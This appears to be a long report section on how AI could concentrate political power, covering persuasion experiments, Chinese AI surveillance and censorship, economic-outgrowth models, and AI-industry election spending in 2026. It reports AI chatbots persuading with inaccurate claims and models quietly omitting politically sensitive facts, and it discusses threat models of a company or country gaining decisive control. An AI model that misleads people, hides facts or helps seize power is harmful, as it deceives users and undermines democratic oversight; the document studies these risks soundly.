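The coached debaters still lost to the AI after spending about eight hours with a tool that showed them what it would have said in their place. The AI normally answered within a second, with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage vanished.

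The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and it tended to be more persuasive when it made more claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A government that did not care about the truth would lose little persuasive power by having its AI make things up.

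In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with nearly 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action takes little money or effort.

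Most of the effect did not last. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was within the margin of error. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

### From a conversation to an election

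Persuasion effects of this size would have fallen far short of changing the Hungarian result. Tisza beat Fidesz by about 928,000 list votes, so Fidesz would have had to win over about 464,000 Tisza voters to draw level. Suppose that 10% of the 6.4 million voters had agreed to a 14-minute political chat with a Fidesz chatbot and, generously, that each point of opinion change had switched the votes of 1% of those who chatted. If the chats had taken place months before the election, the lasting effect of 1.9 points would have switched about 12,000 votes. If they had taken place on the eve of the election, the full effect of 12.9 points would have switched about 83,000.

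Even these figures are probably too high. Many of the people who agreed to chat would already have supported Fidesz. The experiments measured opinions on single policies, and party loyalty is usually harder to change. The participants were also paid for their attention, while most voters would close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. Tisza could also have run its own chatbot.

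Fidesz had a huge reach without AI. Its media were almost the only source of political news in much of the countryside. It lost even though its politicians also shared AI-generated videos attacking Magyar during the campaign. Propaganda had helped Orbán for years, but it could not hide the high prices people saw when they shopped. Freedom House reports that Hungarians also organised large campaign rallies online despite the government's obstacles.

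AI persuasion could still matter in a close election. A shift of 12,000 votes would have decided several national elections in other countries. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Cheap persuasion might also help a small opposition party that cannot afford canvassers.

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach people much more easily, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company, or a government with enough influence over it, could decide which positions the model argues for and which it refuses to defend. A small bias in many conversations might add up, or people might notice it and stop trusting the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the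 effect or make it grow.

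## Face recognition and mass surveillance in China

The Chinese Communist Party gained power in 1949 without AI, but it has since used AI to keep power. The best evidence on whether this works is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), a study of the face recognition systems that Chinese police bought between 2013 and 2019. It found that police bought more of these systems after local unrest, that the systems reduced later unrest, and that the contracts made the suppliers more innovative.

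### How unrest led to purchases

Beraja and colleagues took their figures on unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats (such as boycott threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. The researchers then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population.

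The average prefecture, an administrative unit between a province and a county, had about 2.4 events of unrest and signed 1.7 of these security contracts per quarter. When unrest rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), purchases rose by roughly 0.7 contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters.

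Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A local boom, for example, might bring in migrant workers with grievances and also give the police more money. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local output, population and government revenue, and then used the weather as a further test. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it doesn't otherwise give the police an obvious reason to buy face recognition. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest probably led to them.

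Weather has little effect on unrest on days when nobody wants to protest, so the economists let its estimated effect differ on days with unrest elsewhere in China. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the economists less room to pick predictors that gave the result they wanted. This method gave a larger estimate of the effect of unrest on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption that weather affected purchases only through unrest.

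The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, early case of a state using AI so that it needs fewer people to keep control.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues asked if weather that usually brings more unrest had less effect in prefectures that already owned a lot of police AI. A simple comparison of prefectures could make it look as if AI caused unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble.

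An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. If the weather would normally have added eight events, it would add about six in a prefecture with that much more AI and about four in one with that much more of both. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, presumably because the police could not watch all the video themselves.

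AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect efficient local governments that like new technology. Another possible explanation is that city leaders hoping for promotion both bought AI and suppressed protests in other ways, but the effect of the weather did not vary noticeably with leaders' chances of promotion.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. The police chose how much AI to buy, whereas they could not control the weather, and places that bought a lot may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The estimate is also imprecise: without extra controls, it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. And if the police became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a fall in unrest that had not happened. This explanation is less likely because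 the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are to the censors. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### What the suppliers gained

The economists measured innovation by counting the new software that firms had to register with the government. They looked at firms that won their first police contract just after a quarter of above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more programs than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra programs were for commercial customers such as shops. The contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a firm would start exporting.

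Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect, probably because police contracts give a firm access to huge collections of faces and video, which it can use to improve other products. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out, so the gains probably added to the industry's total output.

These results suggest a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases improve the suppliers' technology, and better technology helps the police control unrest. However, Beraja and colleagues tested the parts of the loop separately and did not measure whether the extra software made later policing more effective, so the full loop is a plausible inference.

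Small crises are enough to keep the loop going. A protest over unpaid wages doesn't justify a state of emergency, and the contract that follows looks like any other police purchase. But the police still have the system when the next protest starts. Over several years, many small crises can therefore build up the kind of power that a leader on a crisis route tries to take all at once. Outsiders could see much of this happening, since the economists found the contracts in a Ministry of Finance database.

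The loop may also have helped China gain a lead in face recognition. When the study appeared, Chinese firms held the top four places in a US government accuracy ranking. It is less clear that the loop would help in the same way with language models, which learn mostly from text that is not in police files. Chinese developers also have to meet censorship rules that their foreign rivals do not. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a national standard that requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk.

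### Language models as censors and monitors

The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before language models were widely used. Since then the party has found new uses for AI. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) cites the analyst Bill Bishop, who thought party leaders had begun to treat AI as a tool of social control as well as an industry to regulate.

According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned posts within seconds. The law requires Chinese companies to police what their users post, which has created a market for AI censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built such tools and sell them to smaller firms, so they profit from making censorship cheaper, much as the makers of face recognition profited from unrest. But in more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues found that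 firms still wanted people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive.

Chatbots also censor their own answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries questions in six languages about political figures. All showed some censorship, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. Some models refused to answer, while others left out or played down important facts, which a reader is less likely to notice. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model avoids sensitive topics in several languages, and that models trained on its answers pick up this behavior. This suggests that the censorship is partly in the model itself, and that people who download R1 and run it abroad may get censored answers too.

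The Chinese state also uses language models in its prisons and courts. Ryan and colleagues report that Fujian province's prison authority uses DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments into profiles. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the advice of an AI system has to explain why and submit a form for approval. Such a rule could help catch corrupt decisions, but it also makes dropping a case more work than following the system's advice to prosecute. Prosecutors and judges already have little independence, and 99.7% of criminal cases in 2024 ended in conviction.

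OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains some of the most detailed evidence on monitoring. It describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on secret operations against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to these reports, 300 people in one province worked on the operations, and teams there had tried out the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The reports said the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it found online activity that closely matched some of the claims.

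ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without it. A refusal by one company's model is a weak safeguard when a government can run an open model on its own computers. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that the company has also banned accounts that asked for help designing tools to monitor social media, and that it found more such accounts in 2026. The earlier users typically did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring, so they may have planned to use other models for that.

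### The cost of reading everyone

A GeekWire column repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that total surveillance used to require large numbers of human informants and that AI removes that need. A rough calculation supports him on the cost of reading.

Language models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If a government can record 10,000 tokens a day of what a person writes, reads and says, that adds up to 3.65 million tokens a year. At $2 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $7.30. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens for its V3.2 model, which would reduce the annual cost to about $1.

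| Price per million word-pieces | One person for a year | East Germany in 1989 (16.4 million people) | China (1.4 billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $7.30 | $120 million | $10.2 billion |
| $0.28 | $1.02 | $17 million | $1.4 billion |

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 residents. It also had between 170,000 and 190,000 informants. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour to get through one resident's daily text, and could cover 16 residents in an eight-hour day. Reading everyone's text would have taken about a million people working every day of the year, far more than the Stasi had. Unlike the Stasi, a government with a cheap language model does not have to choose whom to watch, because the model can process everyone's text.

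The comparison makes AI look better than it is in some ways. The Stasi's staff also spied abroad, checked passports and guarded officials. Its informants could win people's trust and hear things those people would never write down. The calculation also leaves out the cost of collecting the text and turning speech into writing. But Longview Philanthropy points out that governments and companies already collect data faster than they can analyse it, so for many of them reading may be the main missing step.

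Somebody also has to act on the results. Suppose one East German in 10,000, or 1,640 people, was organising opposition, and a model identified 99% of them but also flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,624 organisers and about 164,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organiser. A second, more careful model could remove many of the errors, but the police would probably still have far more suspects than they could investigate properly.

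### What surveillance has failed to prevent

China's surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022. On November 24 an apartment building fire in Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that pandemic restrictions had delayed the rescue. Within days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities. Some in Shanghai called for President Xi Jinping to resign. On December 7 the government dropped most of its pandemic rules. The protests were probably only part of the reason, because the virus was already spreading fast and the economy was weak.

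Face recognition is most useful against people the police already suspect, or for finding protesters afterwards. In 2022 the same rules had angered people all over the country, and many who protested had never done so before. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors' software no words to search for. But surveillance helped the police once the protests had begun. Protesters told reporters that officers had called or visited them after tracing their phones, and the movement soon ended. The protests are therefore consistent with *AI-tocracy*, which found that AI made unrest less likely but did not eliminate it.

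Errors are another limit on surveillance. In Xinjiang, police used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to select members of the Uyghur minority for investigation and arrest. Early versions wrongly classified some people as "high risk", according to Ryan and colleagues, yet the police had orders to follow the system without question. Such errors do terrible harm to the people arrested. They harm a ruler less, because the fear of arbitrary arrest may keep others quiet, but they also waste police time and can turn loyal people into enemies.

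Officials can also mislead their superiors about how well a system works. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI banned reported that his unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. An official whose superiors count posts has a reason to produce more of them even if they get little response. The same problem could affect surveillance if a police chief had to justify an expensive system by the number of suspects it found. People who know that the state reads their messages will also hide their opinions, so a ruler may have more data but a worse idea of what the public thinks.

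### Keeping power and gaining it

Surveillance is most useful to a ruler who already controls a state. The Chinese government can require phone companies to hand over data, match faces against identity photographs, and send police to a suspect's home. It does not need better AI than other countries to do this, because its opponents are its own citizens, who have no police or access to other people's records. DeepSeek's free models may be good enough for much of this surveillance. A long lead in AI therefore matters less for this route to lasting control than for a coup or a contest between states.

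AI surveillance could also protect a ruler from his own circle. Longview Philanthropy warns that cheap monitoring could extend to any political opponent, "from protestors to judges". A ruler could monitor his generals too, and might learn of a plot before the plotters had won over enough officers. Nobody has measured this effect. *AI-tocracy* is about local unrest, so its results cannot show whether AI makes a coup or a split in the leadership less likely.

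East Germany shows that knowing about opposition is not enough to stop it. The Stasi had reported growing discontent throughout 1989. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces, which had prepared to stop them, let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance would have given the leadership more names, but the leadership would still have needed people willing to arrest or shoot the marchers. The danger would be greater if a government also automated its enforcement.

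Someone still trying to gain power has less use for mass surveillance. A general planning a coup could use it to find officers who might join him, and a politician could use it to find secrets to blackmail a rival with. But neither usually has lawful access to a whole country's messages, and gaining such access would take time and might expose the plan. A technology company might already have the data, but it would have no police force to act on what it learned.

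An elected leader who wants to escape the limits on his office is better placed than any of them. He controls the police and may have a legal way to get the data, as President Bukele does under El Salvador's state of emergency. He could start with criminals, whom most voters want the police to catch, and later use the same system against journalists and judges. American law already permits some of this, which is one reason Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

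## Wealth from AI: growth, election money and state revenue

A country or company with a lead in AI could also gain control by becoming so rich that governments depend on it. It would need far more wealth than anyone has now. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. The leader would have to grow in a way its rivals could not match. Its owners could then turn the wealth into control by paying for election campaigns, or by replacing workers as the state's main source of revenue.

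### Growth that speeds up with size

If a rich country and a poorer one grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. If the leader's economy is 1.25 times as large as the follower's and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be 1.25 times as large in a century.

The ratio does change if larger economies grow faster. The simplest equation for this is dY/dt = kY², where Y is output and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output. With k = 1, a leader that starts at 1.25 and a follower that starts at 1 grow as follows.

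| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 0.78 | 50 | 4.55 | 11 |

The follower reaches 1.25, the leader's starting point, at time 0.2, and stays exactly 0.2 behind from then on. The ratio of their outputs still grows, because the leader's output multiplies by a larger factor in each successive 0.2 of time. At time 0.8 the leader's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only a period before energy, materials or something else runs short.

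### Why AI might speed up growth

According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, income per person in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The argument that AI could change this starts from the supply of workers. A country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot quickly add more people to use them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, they would produce more output, and so on.

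MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related argument about research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the amount done by humans. Once AI does about as much thinking as humans do, total research effort would start to grow extremely fast. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

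MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast largely on recent trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another threefold. Together, these gains exceed thirtyfold a year. They assume that such trends will continue past the point where AI matches human researchers, and that more thinking leads to more technology. They accept that progress would be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

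Rapid progress would also weaken elections. If a century of change took ten years, a president's four-year term would contain as much change as forty years do now, and voters could respond only at the end of the term.

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. They could be wrong, since none of them has seen an economy in which machines do all the work. The rest of this route depends heavily on whether AI speeds up growth a lot. With ordinary exponential growth, a country that led in AI would get richer, but its rivals would keep their share of the world economy.

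### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the accelerating equation to countries. If every country followed it and none traded, the largest would eventually produce more than 99% of world output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken an international norm. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, and calls its conclusions tentative.

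Trade makes this much harder. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the United States had 25% of world output and kept to itself, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might reach it alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. This estimate presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, since multiplying a 25% share by eight would give more than 100%.

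No country makes everything it needs, so the leader would lose output if it stopped trading. Forethought considers a case in which this cuts every country's output to a third of its earlier level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its output doubled every year, it would be back at its old level in under two years. It might also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

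The assumption that everyone would lose equally favors the leader. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and gallium production, which China dominates, scores close to 9,800. The United States could not replace these suppliers quickly, and a country that controlled one of them could hurt the leader more than the leader's embargo hurt it.

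### How fast technology spreads

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. They can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. The same thing happens in AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to work through a question. Forethought thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on the answers.

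The leader's own companies would have a strong reason to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by directing workers in, say, German factories to build robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

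To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Forethought thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, and suggests two groups that might make one. A bloc of allies might want to outgrow authoritarian states, and could build on the present limits on chip exports. The economic route to power could also begin with a coup, if the small group that took over the country then used obedient AI systems to control its trade.

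A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong expects spying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems in a data centre. The argument is good for secrets kept inside the company but much weaker for products, because people abroad can take apart a robot the company has sold there. So far AI has spread quickly, with the best freely available models a few months behind the best closed ones.

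Fear of being excluded later might also stop a bloc from forming. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them agree to trade only with one another until they have left the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought doubts that the fear would be decisive, since a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

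Even a country that had pulled ahead might lose its lead once technology reached its limits and others caught up. Forethought suggests it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and nobody knows whether the first country to arrive could keep others out.

### A model of leads that fade or grow

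*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the competition between a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Copying and other forces shrink these gaps, while several kinds of feedback widen them.

A country's lead in AI can grow through feedback even without AI that improves itself. Using AI widely teaches the country how to make it better, and better AI gets used more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the product of these two effects' strengths is greater than the product of the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would otherwise close. For example, if both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the product of the rates is 0.04. Two effects of 0.3 would then make the lead grow (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), while two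 effects of 0.1 would let it fade (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires a difference in growth rates of about 26 percentage points a year. In the remaining runs the lead grew, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

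These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each value at random from a range he had chosen. The range for the feedback from AI to better AI ran from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five-eighths of the runs AI progress sped up further progress by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. He also assumed that AI could replace human workers perfectly and would follow instructions. The model is more useful for showing that the outcome depends mainly on whether AI speeds up its own improvement.

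It also casts doubt on whether physical bottlenecks would hold a leader back. Shortages of chips and electricity do slow the leader, but a richer country can spend more to relieve them. This explains almost all of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-improving AI, though there were only 82.

A follower does best if it acts early. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then tries to restrict the leader's chips, investment and learning. When AI progress sped up further AI progress, even the strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. They worked much better when the lead came from investment.

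### Whether one company could do it

Forethought considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital, far too much for the company to buy.

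Forethought therefore imagines a company that has $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build copies of themselves, and nine months left before its monopoly ends. If their value doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then. But Forethought expected it to double about once a year soon after AI matched human workers, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years to reach the same total. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved itself well beyond the level of human workers. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening while it built an industrial base that could produce weapons.

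Competition is a more immediate obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and AI that did most jobs better might eventually earn a similar share of the economy. That would happen only if its owners could charge something like a human wage. If several companies sold equally good AI, they would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of running it, and most of the gain would go to customers.

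There is real competition at present. On Akimitsu's figures, the market for leading AI models, measured by use, scores about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, about what nine equal companies would score. Cloud computing scores 1,410. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and they could try to keep both markets below that level by blocking mergers.

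Antitrust law is slow, though. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020 and won the main ruling in August 2024. A company that automated its research might gain and use a monopoly in less time. The authorities also have little power over the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because these are abroad or controlled by foreign states.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

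AI companies and their investors have already entered politics. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took part in the November 2026 US congressional elections. Leading the Future favors light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stricter rules.

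According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate is not evidence that its money worked better. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate.

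The candidate was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for a seat in Manhattan. According to NDTV Profit's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June even though the side supporting him spent almost twice as much. The result may still have frightened other politicians who were considering regulating AI.

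The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations from two of its donors. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided in November. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency firms, but AI groups were also on the losing side in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Leading the Future and an allied group backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost to Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law.

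Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also describes a strong national swing against Republicans, so it is hard to tell how much the AI money itself put voters off.

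The super PACs spent only part of the money that rich people in technology gave to political causes. Miller and colleagues put the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mostly for Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. These donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and other issues, so counting all their political spending as AI money would exaggerate the AI industry's effort.

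### What political money buys

Research on American elections suggests that money changes fewer votes than donors hope. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on whom people chose in general elections. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries, where voters can't choose between candidates by party. This may be why Leading the Future prefers to spend on primaries, as UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

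Money is better at buying access to people already in office. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. The organisation told a random group of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors.

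Access to politicians does not guarantee their agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Donalds then came out in favour of the state AI rules that the group's funders oppose, and he won. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the group helped most, wants federal safeguards for AI.

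Stopping a law is much easier than passing one. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so an opponent can stop it at any one of these stages. This matters for the economic route to power because a company that was outgrowing its rivals would need very little new legislation. It would mainly need the government to go a few years without taxing it heavily, breaking it up or taking it over.

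A much richer company could afford to spend far more on elections than companies did in 2026. All candidates, parties and outside groups together spent about $16 billion on the 2024 US federal elections. A company with a yearly profit of $1 trillion could match that with 1.6% of its profit. Election spending already seems to have only a small effect on voters, and in 2026 voters could punish politicians for taking such money. But the company could also hire lobbyists, fund think tanks, buy newspapers and promise politicians well-paid jobs.

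### When the state does not need its taxpayers

Governments now depend on workers for much of their revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax provided about 11%. If AI replaced most workers and tax revenue came from AI companies instead, politicians would lose a selfish reason to care about everyone else.

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing example. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let rulers keep taxes low and spend freely, so people demanded less of a say in government. He also suggested that it let rulers pay for larger security forces.

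Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared countries with their own past, in some cases over more than a century, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them less democratic. Many oil states had been autocracies before they found oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to help autocrats only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money as well as how much there is.

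Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world since it found a large oil field in 1969. It had already been a democracy for generations, with honest officials and strong parties. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund now worth around $2 trillion. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return, currently put at 3% a year. A government therefore cannot easily win an election by spending the money from an oil boom.

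A country could treat AI similarly, by taxing AI companies and paying the money to citizens. This would deal with poverty, and Norway's experience suggests that a strong democracy could manage the wealth without being corrupted by it. But most Norwegians still have jobs, the state collects a great deal of tax from them, and the government would suffer if they went on strike. We therefore can't infer from Norway what would happen to a democracy in which almost nobody's work is needed.

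Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that companies and governments invest in education and health largely because they need people to work, and would stop if AI did the work. They want to spread AI widely so that ordinary people can still earn something with it, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

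The evidence on oil is about rulers who became independent of their taxpayers, not oil companies that ruled countries. Many governments nationalised oil companies once those companies became important enough. An AI company that supplied most of a state's revenue would also risk being nationalised. It would have more bargaining power than an oil company if it could move its work to computers abroad, which an oil company cannot do with an oil field, or if government departments ran on its systems.

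*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people have influence over the economy, culture and the state partly because all three need people to take part. As AI replaces people in each area, they lose influence there, which makes it harder to resist losing influence in the others. This can happen without anyone planning it. For example, a firm might automate to cut costs and then lobby for rules that suit automated firms. The process could end with AI systems that serve nobody's interests, or with a few people in charge of those systems. Only the second outcome would be political control by an actor with a lead in AI.

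### Voters who can still vote

People who lose their jobs to AI would still have the right to vote, and good reason to use it. In an interview with Qureshi, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said she does not expect countries such as the United States to take that right away. She described a country that still holds elections, but where party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer people the most generous payments. Voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy, large investments and much of what people read.

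Several parts of Hadshar's scenario could turn out wrong. An outsider could run against the party insiders, as has happened in many countries, and a candidate could promise both the payments and an end to the companies' influence. Voters in 2026 readily turned against an industry that had spent heavily to win them over. Hadshar herself thinks AI could help large numbers of people to organise, and she said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving now.

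### The Apex AI scenario

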